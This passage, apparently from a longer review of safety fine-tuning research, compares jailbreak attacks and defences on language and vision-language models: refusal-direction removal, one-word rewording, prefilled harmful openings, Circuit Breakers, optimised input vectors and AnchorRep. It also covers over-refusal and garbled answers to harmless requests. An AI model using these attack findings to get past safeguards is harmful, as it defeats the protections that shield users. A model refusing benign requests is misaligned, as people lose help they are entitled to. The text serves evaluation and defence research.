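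Both teams propose simulating the manipulation during training. Yu and colleagues remove the refusal direction during some of the training and recompute it every four steps, which lowered the attack success rate on Llama 3 from 53.3% to 10.4%. Xie and colleagues compute the direction once, from the starting model, and remove it at random layers and tokens, which lowered their rate on Llama 3 from 92.5% to 0.2%. When they tried recomputing the direction during training, as Yu and colleagues had done, 75.8% of attacks still succeeded, so whether recomputing works may depend on details of the training setup.

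With the training method that Xie and colleagues prefer, attacks on Llama-2-7B succeeded 0.0% of the time using the starting model's refusal direction and 36.9% of the time using the trained model's own. The training stopped the exact manipulation it simulated, but an attacker could still partly undo the model's refusals by computing a new direction.

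## Vision-language models: safety gains that depend on the wording of the test

Safety training can teach a model to refuse requests that are worded like its training examples, rather than requests that are harmful. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found this in vision-language models, which take an image with a text request and reply in text. After safety fine-tuning, one such model refused almost every harmful request in a standard test. When the researchers reworded the requests to begin with a particular common word, the model gave an unsafe answer to about half of them within three tries.

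Despite this result, safety fine-tuning did make jailbreaking harder, since the same rewording worked on about 90% of requests before the training. But the improvement was much smaller than the standard test suggested.

### How words became linked to refusals

The training data came from VLGuard, a public dataset of images paired with requests. Harmful requests come with stock refusals and harmless ones with ordinary answers. Training minimises

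ℓᵤ(θ; Dᵤ) + γ · ℓᵣ(θ; Dᵣ),

where θ stands for the model's weights, Dᵤ is the harmful data, Dᵣ is the harmless data and γ sets the balance between them. Nothing in this loss determines which features of a request the model should use to tell the two apart.

One common question word opened more than 80% of the harmless requests, while "share" appeared only in harmful ones. A model can therefore do well in training by relying partly on the opening word. That word is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with harm.

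Word counts can't show that a model learned the shortcut, so Chen and colleagues tested for it directly. Rewording harmful requests without the question word had little effect. Replacing that word with a blank made refusal much more likely, while blanking out "share" made it less likely. Adding noise or blur to the images, or changing their colours, changed the success rate of the rewording by less than a percentage point, so the shortcut was in the text.

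The most persuasive evidence comes from a model trained on a different preference dataset, SPA-VL. Starting harmless requests with the same question word raised this model's refusal rate from about 39% to 79%. The word's ordinary meaning can't explain why it made one model answer more often and the other refuse more often.

### Results before and after rewording

The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, on VLGuard. "Mixed" and "post-hoc" are two versions of supervised training on VLGuard. NPO and RMU are forms of machine unlearning, the remedy that Chen and colleagues propose. The harmful requests were reworded to start with the question word, and the harmless ones to start with "share".

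| Model | ASR, original wording | ASR, reworded, one try | ASR, reworded, three tries | Harmless requests refused, original wording | Harmless requests refused, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 64.3% | 74.4% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Mixed | 0.2% | 24.7% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| Post-hoc | 0.2% | 25.3% | 46.8% | 2.7% | 90.8% |
| NPO | 2.5% | 7.0% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| RMU | 1.3% | 5.1% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

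Chen and colleagues call the rewording a one-word attack, although it can change more than the first word of the sentence. For their main results, they allow three rewordings per request and count a success if any of them works. The mixed model's rise from 0.2% to 55.0% therefore reflects both the wording and the extra attempts. With one attempt, the success rate rises to 24.7%.

Mixed training lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 64 points on the original wording, 50 points on one rewording and 35 points on three rewordings. Most of the percentages are consistent with a test set of 442 requests. If that is the size, the 95% interval for the 35-point reduction is about 30 to 41 points. The full results cover models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, full and restricted fine-tuning, and four test sets. In all 24 comparisons, the model with supervised safety training had a lower ASR on reworded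 requests than its starting model, by at least 10 points.

Two of the trained models resisted reworded VLGuard requests better than their starting models did. Both had an ASR of 69.2% on these requests, compared with 95.3% and 91.9% for the starting models. The starting models' lower ASRs of 64.7% and 68.1% were measured on the original wording, so they don't show that training reduced resistance.

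The judge probably inflated all these rates because it scored replies on whether they were detailed and relevant to the request, not whether they were harmful. A sensible safety warning could therefore count as a successful attack. The refusal rate, which doesn't depend on that judgement, also shows a real gain. With one rewording, the starting model refused 3.6% of harmful requests and the mixed model refused 70.1%.

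### Refusing harmless questions

The training did make over-refusal worse. When a harmless VLGuard request began with "share", the mixed model refused 91.8% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the starting model.

The mixed model also refused many harmless requests in their original wording. On SPA-VL, its refusal rate for these requests rose from 14.7% to 68.7%. The ASR for harmful requests from the same dataset fell from 46.4% to 14.3%, but some of this apparent safety gain probably comes from the model refusing more requests in general, rather than detecting harm better.

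### Machine unlearning as a remedy

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data or knowledge from a trained model. Because it doesn't teach the model to answer harmful requests with refusals, Chen and colleagues expected it to avoid the link between opening words and refusals. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the harmful material as something the model should become less likely to produce. Representation misdirection (RMU) scrambles the model's activations on it by minimising the average of

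‖M(x) − c·v‖²,

where M(x) is the activations on harmful material x at chosen layers, v is a random vector and c sets its size. Both methods need a further loss on harmless data, and the unlearning losses alone often made training unstable or ruined the model.

RMU reduced the ASR on three rewordings to 10.2%, and the model refused only 7.6% of reworded harmless requests. The model's accuracy on four tests of questions about images fell by 0.1 to 1.8 points. When RMU used a tenth of the safety data, the model lost less accuracy on all four tests, but the ASR on the three rewordings rose to 22.1%.

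Another drawback is that the models often give irrelevant answers instead of refusing. When given harmful requests in their original wording, the RMU model refused only 4.8% and gave irrelevant answers to 94.0%, while the NPO model refused 51.1% and gave irrelevant answers to 46.4%. An irrelevant answer doesn't help someone who asks for something dangerous, but it also doesn't tell them that the model has declined.

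The comparison also favours unlearning, because the researchers chose the attack's opening word for its role in supervised training and didn't search for a comparable weakness in the unlearned models. Triggers from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the automated search described earlier, succeeded on only 2.3% of requests to the RMU model. But the researchers had optimised these triggers on the starting model, so this was not an adaptive attack.

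The paper claims that unlearning reduces the attack success rate by up to 60.27% and unnecessary refusals by over 84.20%. These figures match percentage-point gaps between unlearned and supervised models on reworded requests, and the first is the largest such gap on VLGuard. Neither figure measures improvement over the starting model.

### The first few tokens of a reply

Refusal training on text models can produce a different shortcut, which Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) call shallow safety alignment. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they found that chat models differed from their unaligned base versions mainly in the first few tokens of a reply to a harmful request.

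To measure this, they paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and fed the answers to both versions of each model one token at a time. At each position k, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D_KL(π_aligned(· | x, y₍<k₎) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₍<k₎)),

which measures how much the two models' predictions for the next token differ, given the request x and the answer so far. The divergence was large at the start and much smaller later. Since chat training teaches much besides safety, the measure alone can't show how much of the difference comes from safety training.

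Qi and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether the opening words of a reply affect its safety. When they made the base version of Llama-2-7B start its replies with a three-word refusal, its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 5.4%. The chat version produced no harmful replies to direct requests, but when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued with harmful content 42.1% of the time.

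Training normally does little to teach a model to recover from a harmful opening to its response. Human-written example refusals don't begin with harmful instructions. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one.

Qi and colleagues therefore trained the chat model to refuse partway through a harmful answer. The safety part of the training minimises the average of

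−log π(r | x, h₍≤k₎),

where r is a refusal and h₍≤k₎ is the first k tokens of a harmful answer. Half the time k was zero, and otherwise it was a random number up to 100. They used 256 such examples, together with harmless requests that the original model had answered.

The attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with five harmful tokens supplied, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40. GCG's success rate on one set of requests fell from 65.6% to 19.0%, although the training had not included GCG triggers. General ability changed little. These figures are means over three runs and compare the same model before and after training, so they support the claim that safety fine-tuning makes models harder to jailbreak on average. The model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

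### Later work on shallow alignment

Two later studies propose similar explanations for why safety training has so little effect after the opening of a reply. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B and attributes it to a weaker training signal at later positions. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the signal might weaken. Once a reply has begun as a refusal, even the base model can predict most of the rest, so there is little left to learn.

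Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this. If the base model gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its prediction at that token is at most C√(2ε), where C is a constant. But in their measurements, these probabilities levelled off at around 0.5. At ε = 0.5 the limit is C, so the theorem does not imply any weakening for the models they measured. The probabilities did rise sharply after the first few tokens, which makes the general explanation plausible.

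Bach and colleagues tried to complete the safety training by penalising tokens that the base model prefers more strongly than the chat model does. The attack success rate with harmful openings fell from 23.0% to 0.5% on Llama-2-7B, from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen2.5-7B. The recovery training of Qi and colleagues did almost as well on Llama-2, at 0.8%, but Bach and colleagues don't report results for that method on the newer models.

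The protection from recovery training also depends on where the harmful text appears. In three runs by Lyu and colleagues, it was strong when that text opened the reply, but noticeably weaker when the text came after a refusal had begun. Even then, the model was far more resistant than one trained on ordinary refusals. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead trains the model to assess the request before committing to a reply. This changes the model's predictions throughout the assessment, rather than mainly in the first few tokens.

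### A test that separates the two explanations

If a fall in attack success rate disappears when someone rewords the requests, either the training may have made the model weaker against the new wording, or the original test may have exaggerated a real improvement. To tell which, researchers need to test the model before and after training on differently worded requests with the same meaning.

Let A₀(w) be the starting model's ASR with wording w, and A₁(w) the trained model's. The gain is

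G(w) = A₀(w) − A₁(w).

If G(w) is negative for some wording, resistance has fallen for that wording and the no-loss claim is false. If G(w) is positive for every wording but smaller for some than for the standard one, the standard test overstated the gain. *Safety Mirage* found the second result.

Both models should get the same number of attempts, and someone should check that the rewordings keep the meaning of the original request, since a softened request may deserve an answer. Picking the most damaging of many wordings also exaggerates the damage if chance affects the scores. Tests should also control how images are attached, because *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that this affects refusals in vision-language models.

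Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, come close to this test for text models. They took 100 harmful requests, all phrased as commands, from a public test set. A language model rewrote each request in seven other grammatical forms, and the researchers checked samples of each form by hand. They then trained three copies of the Llama-3.1-8B base model on ordinary instructions. One copy received no safety examples, one received safety examples phrased only as commands, and one received safety examples in varied forms. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded at least once in ten tries.

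| Wording of the test | No safety examples | Commands only | Varied forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Form most successful against command-only training | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Mean of all eight forms | 66% | 41% | 12% |

Safety examples phrased as commands lowered the attack success rate for every form of request, by 38 points for commands but only 5 points for the most successful form (95% interval about −4 to 14). A test using only commands would have suggested complete protection, while a test using only the most successful form would have found little or no protection. Klerings and colleagues report one training run per condition, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

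They also found a likely cause. In three public collections of training data, between 59% and 87% of the requests they classified were commands, depending on the training stage. In a small Gemma model, they strengthened an internal feature associated with commands while the model read harmful requests that weren't phrased as commands. The model refused every such request it had previously answered, compared with about 18% when they strengthened random features. When they weakened the feature, the model gave harmful answers to only 8% of harmful commands, so its refusals depended only partly on grammar.

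Other studies of text models have found similar shortcuts. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) describes learned associations between sentence structures and subjects that can override refusals. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) found that adding one irrelevant harm-related word to a prompt raised refusals by up to 49 points, while replacing one ordinary word with a synonym lowered refusals of harmless prompts by up to 28 points. These findings show that wording affects refusals, but they don't show whether safety training made any particular wording more dangerous.

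Whether a model appears safer can also depend on which model it is compared with. Training on varied safety examples gave an ASR of 23% for commands, compared with 38% for training on no safety examples and 0% for training on command-only examples. A developer switching from command-only to varied examples would therefore see a worse result on the standard test, even though the average ASR over all eight forms fell from 41% to 12%.

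## Circuit Breakers: a released checkpoint and a retrained model that disagree

Published results for a safety method usually describe one trained model, and another team using the same method may get a model that behaves differently. This happened with Circuit Breakers, a 2024 method that trains a model to stop when it starts to produce harmful text. The public Llama-3 checkpoint scored above its starting model on a test of conversation quality. A version that another team trained in 2026 scored slightly below the starting model and answered most of one set of harmless requests with gibberish. This gap makes it unclear which model, if either, represents the method, though neither result shows that Circuit Breakers lowered jailbreak resistance.

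### How Circuit Breakers works

Refusal training leaves a model able to produce harmful text once an attacker gets past the refusal. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to remove that ability by changing the activations that precede harmful output, whatever prompt led to them. On harmful text, their training minimises

max(0, cos(h(x), h₀(x))),

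where h(x) stands for the activations of the model in training, h₀(x) for those of the starting model, and cos for cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. On a second collection of text, the retain set, it minimises

‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖,

which keeps the activations where they were. The first term has all the weight at the start of training, and the two have equal weight by the end.

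The first term pushes activations away from their old direction without giving them a new one. A model that starts on a harmful answer may therefore produce gibberish instead of a refusal, which Zou and colleagues consider acceptable. Gibberish is a safe reply to a harmful request, but a harmless request that resembles one can trigger the same mechanism.

The training text was chosen to limit this. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the retain set contained ordinary conversations, refusals of harmful requests, and XSTest, the set of harmless prompts that look harmful. The harmful set included answers with the requests removed, because the model would otherwise have refused and never produced the activations that training targets. Training acted on layers 10 and 20 and took about 20 minutes on one graphics card.

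The table gives some of the original attack success rates. Cygnet is another version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from Gray Swan AI, where several team members worked. It combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling activations.

| Attack | Starting model | Circuit Breakers | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Another model rewords the request | 18.7% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
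| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Reply opening supplied | 84.9% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Activations steered towards compliance | 91.2% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| Input vectors optimised | 80.4% | 9.6% | 7.9% |
| Mean of all ten tests | 38.1% | 3.8% | 0.8% |

The rate fell in every test, as it did on Mistral-7B, where the mean dropped from 76.7% to 9.8%. Zou and colleagues called the method "attack-agnostic" because the training had not included any of these attacks.

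### A stronger version of one attack

The 9.6% success rate for attacks using optimised input vectors soon attracted suspicion. Someone who has the weights can replace the vectors that represent a request with any values, including ones that match no real word. Attacks with this much freedom nearly always succeed in other areas of machine learning, so the low rate seemed more likely to reflect a weak attack than a strong defence.

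*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) improved the search method and its starting point, which raised the success rate from 9.6% to 51.7% on the Llama-3 checkpoint and from 15.7% to 57.2% on the Mistral one. Both rates reached 100% when Schwinn and Geisler judged 20 replies per request and counted a success if any was harmful. They also read 20 replies that the judge had labeled harmful and 20 labeled harmless. They found one mistake in the first group and three in the second, so the judge probably didn't inflate the result.

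A success rate of 100% after training can't be lower than the rate before it, so this attack refutes the claim that safety fine-tuning lowers the success rate of every attack, even without a test of the starting models. It doesn't refute the no-loss claim, because that would require a lower rate on the starting models. Schwinn and Geisler ran the attack only on three other models without circuit breakers, where it succeeded every time. The weaker original attack had succeeded on 80.4% and 92.1% of requests to the starting models, so the stronger one would probably have reached 100% there too.

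Some of the original gain seems to be real. With the better search but without the 20 replies, the attack succeeded on 51.7% of requests to the defended Llama-3 model, compared with 80.4% for the weaker search on the starting model. For Mistral, the corresponding figures are 57.2% and 92.1%. As in the purple problem, the training appears to have made attacks harder but not to have stopped a persistent attacker.

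The claim that training lowers the average attack success rate also holds, even if the improved attack succeeds on every request before and after training. Under that assumption, the mean over the ten tests falls from 40.0% to 12.9% for Llama-3, instead of from 38.1% to 3.8%. This calculation uses the other nine results as Zou and colleagues reported them, and stronger versions of those attacks might raise them too. Schwinn and Geisler mention that other evaluators were already finding weaknesses to handwritten jailbreaks.

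They also note that an attack on input vectors is unrealistic when people can reach the model only through a company's service. The results with prompts matter more for such a service, and this re-evaluation left them unchanged.

### Two versions of the Llama-3 model

*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rival defence and compares it with four existing ones, including Circuit Breakers. The researchers retrained the existing methods, partly because the public Circuit Breakers checkpoint scored oddly high on MT-Bench, a test in which a judge model, here Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rates answers to 80 two-part questions in eight categories.

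| | Starting model | Public checkpoint | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench score, out of 10 | 6.44 | 7.20 | 6.24 |
| Replies containing stray turn markers | 0 of 160 | 120 of 160 | 0 of 160 |
| Replies cut off at the length limit | 36 of 160 | 140 of 160 | 34 of 160 |
| Mean length of first replies, in characters | 1,385 | 2,192 | 1,340 |

(The paper gives the retrained model's loss as 0.18, measured from a baseline of 6.42 in its main results.)

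The public checkpoint often added further turns praising itself after it had finished an answer. On one coding question, it wrote the same code as the starting model, added six such turns, and scored 9, compared with 5 for the starting model. The judge apparently mistook length for thoroughness. Zou and colleagues reported no improvement on MT-Bench, with scores of 8.05 before training and 8.00 afterwards. Their scores for the same starting model are much higher, so the two sets of figures aren't on the same scale.

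Wertheizer and colleagues trace the extra turns to a setting shipped with the checkpoint, which gives the end-of-text marker as the stopping point instead of the end-of-turn marker. They suggest that, if the training code read this setting, the model never learned to end its turns. The same symptoms could also arise with no fault in the weights, if the model marks the end of its turn correctly but the software follows the wrong setting and keeps generating. According to the paper, the generation settings list both markers, which counts against this second explanation, though a test script can override those settings.

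Wertheizer and colleagues removed the markers before counting, but anyone can download the checkpoint and settle the matter by looking at its raw output. Cutting each reply at the first stray turn and rescoring it would show how much of the extra 0.76 points came from length. The researchers expect the score would fall to the baseline or below, but they don't report testing this.

### Why the garbling barely affected MT-Bench

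In the main comparison, none of the 2,000 attacks succeeded on the retrained Llama-3 model, but it gave garbled replies to 77.1% of what the paper calls benign prompts. A model that gave garbled replies to three quarters of ordinary questions would be very unlikely to lose only 0.18 points on MT-Bench.

The two figures come from very different prompts. MT-Bench consists of tasks such as writing essays, doing calculations and coding. The garbling test uses 1,320 prompts from the hard part of OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests chosen because they look harmful, such as one about questionable ways to influence people's decisions. The starting model already refused 66.0% of them. Circuit Breakers disrupts activations associated with harm, so these are the harmless prompts most likely to trigger it. The paper's introduction reports incoherent output on 77% of benign responses without mentioning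 that the prompts were chosen because they look harmful.

At least 43 of the 77 percentage points of garbled replies replaced refusals, because the starting model answered only 34.0% of the prompts. The retrained model refused 17.4% of the prompts and answered between 5.5% and 22.9% normally, depending on how many replies were counted as both refusals and garbled. The share of useful answers therefore fell by 11 to 29 points. This is a serious loss for people who ask delicate but legitimate questions, though much smaller than 77 points.

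On MT-Bench, nearly all of the loss came from role-play, where the score fell from 6.30 for the starting model to 4.80 for the retrained one. The average over the other seven categories barely changed, from 6.46 to 6.45. Wertheizer and colleagues attribute the drop to safety training making the model less willing to take on a persona. But the category has only about 20 replies, so a few garbled ones could have had the same effect.

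Zou and colleagues checked for this problem using 500 harmless requests from real conversations with ChatGPT. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a refusal phrase or if its text was improbable enough to be gibberish. The rate on Llama-3 rose from 2.2% to 6.2% with circuit breakers, so their model rarely garbled replies to everyday requests. The test doesn't show how the model treats requests that merely look harmful, so it could still garble many replies on OR-Bench.

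Wertheizer and colleagues compare the two Circuit Breakers models on length, turn markers and MT-Bench, but not on garbling. Running the public checkpoint on the same 1,320 prompts would show whether the garbling comes from the method or only from the retrained copy.

### Whether the retraining was faithful

Wertheizer and colleagues write that they followed the official recipe, but their settings differ from the published ones in at least two ways that could affect garbling.

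One difference is that the original training acted on layers 10 and 20, while the retraining acted on layers 18 to 30. Other experiments in the same paper suggest that the choice of layers matters. With the paper's own method applied at a quarter of Mistral's depth, 12.2% of the model's replies to the OR-Bench prompts were garbled, compared with none at half depth.

The training data also changed. All four existing methods were trained on WildGuardMix, a public collection of harmful and harmless requests. This makes the comparison among those four more even, but Circuit Breakers lost its original retain set, which included XSTest to preserve the model's behaviour on harmless requests. AnchorRep was trained on 200 harmless XSTest prompts for the same purpose, and the garbling test uses this kind of prompt. WildGuardMix may contain similar requests, so the effect of the swap is uncertain. The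 retain set does matter, since Zou and colleagues found that leaving out its refusals made the model more resistant but less capable.

The comparison looks less even given how Wertheizer and colleagues treated CRL, another rival method. CRL's default settings produced gibberish on every benign prompt on Mistral, so they switched to the settings in the original CRL paper. They report no such switch for Circuit Breakers, although its layers differed from those in the original Circuit Breakers paper and 77.1% of the Llama-3 copy's replies were garbled.

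The garbling rate for the retrained Mistral model is also uncertain. The main results give 22.1%, but a table of examples gives 83.1% for what appears to be the same method and model. Garbling would be much less common on Mistral than on Llama-3 if the first figure is right, and slightly more common if the second is.

None of this suggests bad faith. Wertheizer and colleagues have an interest in a result that makes their method look better, but they published their settings, which is why the differences are visible. The 77.1% was measured on Circuit Breakers retrained with new data and new layers, so it can't be taken as the size of the drawback in the method that Zou and colleagues released.

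The retrained models' resistance to attacks is consistent with the original claims. Attacks developed on other models succeeded on about a third of requests to Mistral before training and 1.0% afterwards. For Llama-3, the rate fell from about 2.5% to zero, which is weak evidence because the rate was already low. A garbled reply counts as a failed attack in these figures, so some of the resistance may be the same gibberish that users with harmless requests would see.

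### How well AnchorRep itself works

AnchorRep aims at attacks that someone optimises on one model and then uses on another. It tries to make a model represent harmful prompts differently from other models, measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, let K be a table of how similar every pair of prompts is in that model's activations, adjusted so that its rows and columns average zero. Then

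CKA = tr(K₁K₂) / √(tr(K₁²) · tr(K₂²)),

where tr is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The value is 1 when two models arrange the prompts in the same pattern and close to 0 when the patterns are unrelated. Training lowers the CKA between the defended model and a second, fixed model. Further terms push harmful prompts towards a refusal direction and keep the model's behaviour on harmless ones unchanged. The method needs only 30 harmful prompts and no examples of attacks.

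On 2,000 transferred attacks, the success rate fell from 36.6% to 1.1% for Mistral and from 2.5% to 1.1% for Llama-3, and neither model gave garbled replies to the OR-Bench prompts. Wertheizer and colleagues also attacked five defended models directly with five kinds of attack, using 100 requests in each of the 25 settings. The success rate fell in 21 settings and stayed the same in the other four.

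Seven of the 21 reductions were eight points or less, and chance could account for some of those. For example, a search that rewords requests succeeded on 50% of requests to Llama-3 before training and 42% afterwards. The 95% interval for that difference is about −6 to 22 points. But 21 falls and no rises would be very unlikely if the training had no effect, so the experiment supports the claim that training lowers attack success on average. Optimised input vectors still worked on 40% to 88% of requests to the two largest models. The direct attacks were tested only on AnchorRep, so the results don't show whether it resists them better than Circuit Breakers does.

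The comparison with rival methods depends partly on the paper's choice of thresholds. It defines a target region with at most 2% success for transferred attacks, no garbled replies and at most an eight-point rise in refusals, and reports that only AnchorRep consistently reaches it. On Llama-3, the unlearning method RMU had a transfer rate of 1.0% and almost no extra refusals, and it missed the region only because one reply in 1,320 (0.1%) was garbled. On Mistral, RMU gave almost no protection, so AnchorRep has a substantial advantage on that model.

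The paper's explanation for AnchorRep's success is weaker than its results. Wertheizer and colleagues describe lowering the CKA as the core security mechanism, but when they removed the CKA term on Mistral, no attacks succeeded. Over-refusal, however, rose by 32.4 points instead of 4.1. The protection in that experiment must have come from the other terms, with the CKA term helping to limit their side effects. The motivating evidence is also mixed. Attacks transferred more often between models with similar representations when both belonged to the same family (a correlation of 0.91, or 0.78 before excluding one model), but slightly less often when the families differed (−0.34). The reported defences all use a second model from a different family.

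### Cygnet, whose weights are closed

Cygnet had the best results in the original Circuit Breakers paper and is the hardest of its models to check. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) tests a new reviewing procedure on a paper that ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rejected in 2025. One of the original reviewers asked why Cygnet could not be tested in its original setup. ChatGPT-5.1, which was used to check the reviews, labelled this point inaccurate on the grounds that Cygnet was proprietary and people had tested it through Gray Swan's API.

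Wang and colleagues don't treat the AI's judgements as correct, and this judgement is a poor answer even if its facts are right. Outsiders can't repeat a test on a model that is proprietary, but that doesn't make it a mistake to ask for one.

Outsiders could still make some useful comparisons through an interface. Cygnet's starting model is public, so they could send the same jailbreak prompts to both models and see whether fewer succeeded against Cygnet. But a lower success rate might come from a filter around the model instead of its training, and the company could change the system between tests. Outsiders also could not attack the model's activations or input vectors.

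Cygnet's results most need checking against those attacks. Optimised input vectors succeeded against Cygnet 7.9% of the time, compared with 9.6% for the public Llama-3 checkpoint. Schwinn and Geisler raised the Llama-3 rate to 100% with a few changes to the attack. Cygnet may be just as vulnerable, but they could test only the two models that Zou and colleagues had released, and Cygnet was not one of them.

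### What outsiders can conclude from each kind of release

With the weights and code, Schwinn and Geisler could re-evaluate Circuit Breakers by changing the attack inside the original code and keeping the same judge. The rise in attack success to 100% must therefore come from their changes. With the training code and data as well, an outsider can retrain the model with several seeds and check whether the released checkpoint is typical.

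An outsider who has the weights but not the training code can still confirm a counter-example about one model. They run the same attack on the trained model and its starting point, and if the attack works clearly more often on the trained one, the no-loss claim is false for that model. Showing that the training method is to blame is harder, because the cause may be an incidental detail, such as the stopping marker in the public Circuit Breakers checkpoint. Failed attacks are also weaker evidence of robustness than successful attacks are of weakness, because the attacker may not have tried hard enough.

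If a team releases its code but not its weights, outsiders have to train a new model. If that model behaves differently from the published one, the cause could be chance, a changed setting or a mistake by either team, and outsiders can't tell which without the original. The retrained TAR model's high compliance on HarmBench would have been similarly hard to interpret if Tamirisa and colleagues hadn't released their model. But if several new runs all made the model easier to jailbreak, that would be good evidence against the recipe as the code implements it, whatever happened in the original run.

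When a team releases neither, readers can check whether the reported figures are consistent and try to rebuild the method from its description. A rebuilt model that behaves differently proves little, since the description may omit a detail that matters. Someone with access through an interface can show that a jailbreak works on the finished system, but can't show that safety training caused the vulnerability without access to the starting model too. A report that training made a closed model easier to jailbreak is a reason to run the experiment on an open one, and so are Cygnet's zeros.

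## Fine-tuning 150 checkpoints: how much safety scores vary by chance

The two Circuit Breakers models were trained with different settings, but models trained with identical settings can also differ. Fraser and colleagues measured this by fine-tuning 150 checkpoints from two small models. In the widest case, a model fulfilled 73% or 82% of harmful requests, depending on the training seed. They fine-tuned on harmless data, so the figure doesn't transfer directly to safety fine-tuning. Studies that repeated safety training mostly found smaller differences between runs, though these were often large enough to produce a five-point change by chance.

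### Seeds, epochs and repeated replies

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two public sets of everyday instructions, Dolly and Alpaca, using 14,624 examples from each. They also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same instructions. They ran each of these six combinations of model and training data with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs (passes through the training data).

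The harmfulness score is the share of SORRY-Bench's 440 harmful requests that the model fulfilled, according to a judge model. All the requests were direct, with no jailbreak applied. Training on Dolly or Alpaca raised the score substantially with every seed, but the size of the rise varied by seed. The widest gap between seeds was for the Llama model after four epochs on Dolly.

Some of that gap may come from randomness in the replies rather than in the training. Models usually choose each word partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. At zero, the model always picks the most probable word. Fraser and colleagues used 0.7 as their more realistic setting. For an average score of 78%, reply sampling would cause the most variation if every request had the same 78% chance of success. The standard deviation of the score would then be √(0.78 × 0.22/440), or about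 2 points, and the scores from five tests would typically span 4.6 points. Training differences therefore probably account for much of the nine-point gap.

Repeated tests of the same checkpoint also gave different scores, and the spread was generally wider for fine-tuned models than for the starting models. One checkpoint, when asked for abuse aimed at Asian students, rebuked the user on one try and wrote the abuse on another. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measures this kind of variation in four chat models. With five replies per request at a temperature of 1, the label (refusal, partial answer or full answer) changed at least once for 13% to 24% of requests. At a temperature of 0, it still changed for 5% to 12%, partly because of tiny differences in computation and partly because of judge errors. The overall score varies less than these figures suggest, because changes in opposite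 directions cancel out.

Further epochs raised the harmfulness score or left it at its new level. However, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* had reported a small drop between one and five epochs, so the trend does not always hold.

Two comparisons in the study could change direction:

- Llama models gave more harmful answers on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero. The ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one run might have found the opposite.
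- Training the Llama model on its own answers to Dolly's questions made it safer than the starting model after one epoch, but slightly less safe after enough further training.

### How far this applies to safety fine-tuning

In ordinary fine-tuning, nothing in the loss rewards a refusal, so a model's refusals can drift differently in every run. Safety fine-tuning rewards refusals directly, which should keep compliance with plain harmful requests near zero regardless of the seed. Jailbreak prompts are often unlike the training data, though, so responses to them may still drift. The spread that Fraser and colleagues found is therefore probably too high an estimate for direct requests after safety fine-tuning, but may be a reasonable one for jailbreaks.

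Their starting models are another reason for caution. The paper describes both as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the versions that Meta and Mistral published without instruction tuning. If the researchers used those versions, the models had little safety training to lose.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The study used 75 base models with a billion weights each, trained on 25 sets of pre-training data with three seeds per set. Each model went through the same post-training twice, with only the order of the examples changed, which produced 150 checkpoints. Post-training consisted of a supervised stage that included safety data, then a stage of mostly general preference training. The post-training seed accounted for 19% of the variance in how often jailbreak prompts worked, with a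 95% interval of 11% to 37%. The pre-training data and the pre-training run accounted for the rest.

In a separate check, Chang and colleagues repeated only the preference training, using three seeds and the same supervised model. The gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates ranged from 2.8 to 7.6 points across seven benchmarks. On SORRY-Bench, the rates were 67.4%, 70.1% and 71.6%. Repeating a run with the same seed changed the rates by only 0.1 to 1.6 points, so most of the difference came from the order of the examples.

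The seed also affected which attack worked best. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the most successful was the same in 67% of model pairs with different post-training seeds, and in 27% of pairs with different pre-training runs. A claim that safety fine-tuning leaves a model weakest against a particular attack may therefore be true of only one checkpoint.

*DACE* (2026) reports smaller variation for two methods that are closer to pure safety training. The methods are DACE, which trains an attacking model and a defending model together, and a rival called MAGIC. Across three seeds each on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the standard deviation of the ASR on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, was 0.70 points for DACE and 1.55 for MAGIC. The two methods' ASRs differed by 12.83 points, far more than variation between seeds can explain. The paper treats the methods' ranking on harmless requests and on instruction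 following as noise.

### How many runs a five-point change needs

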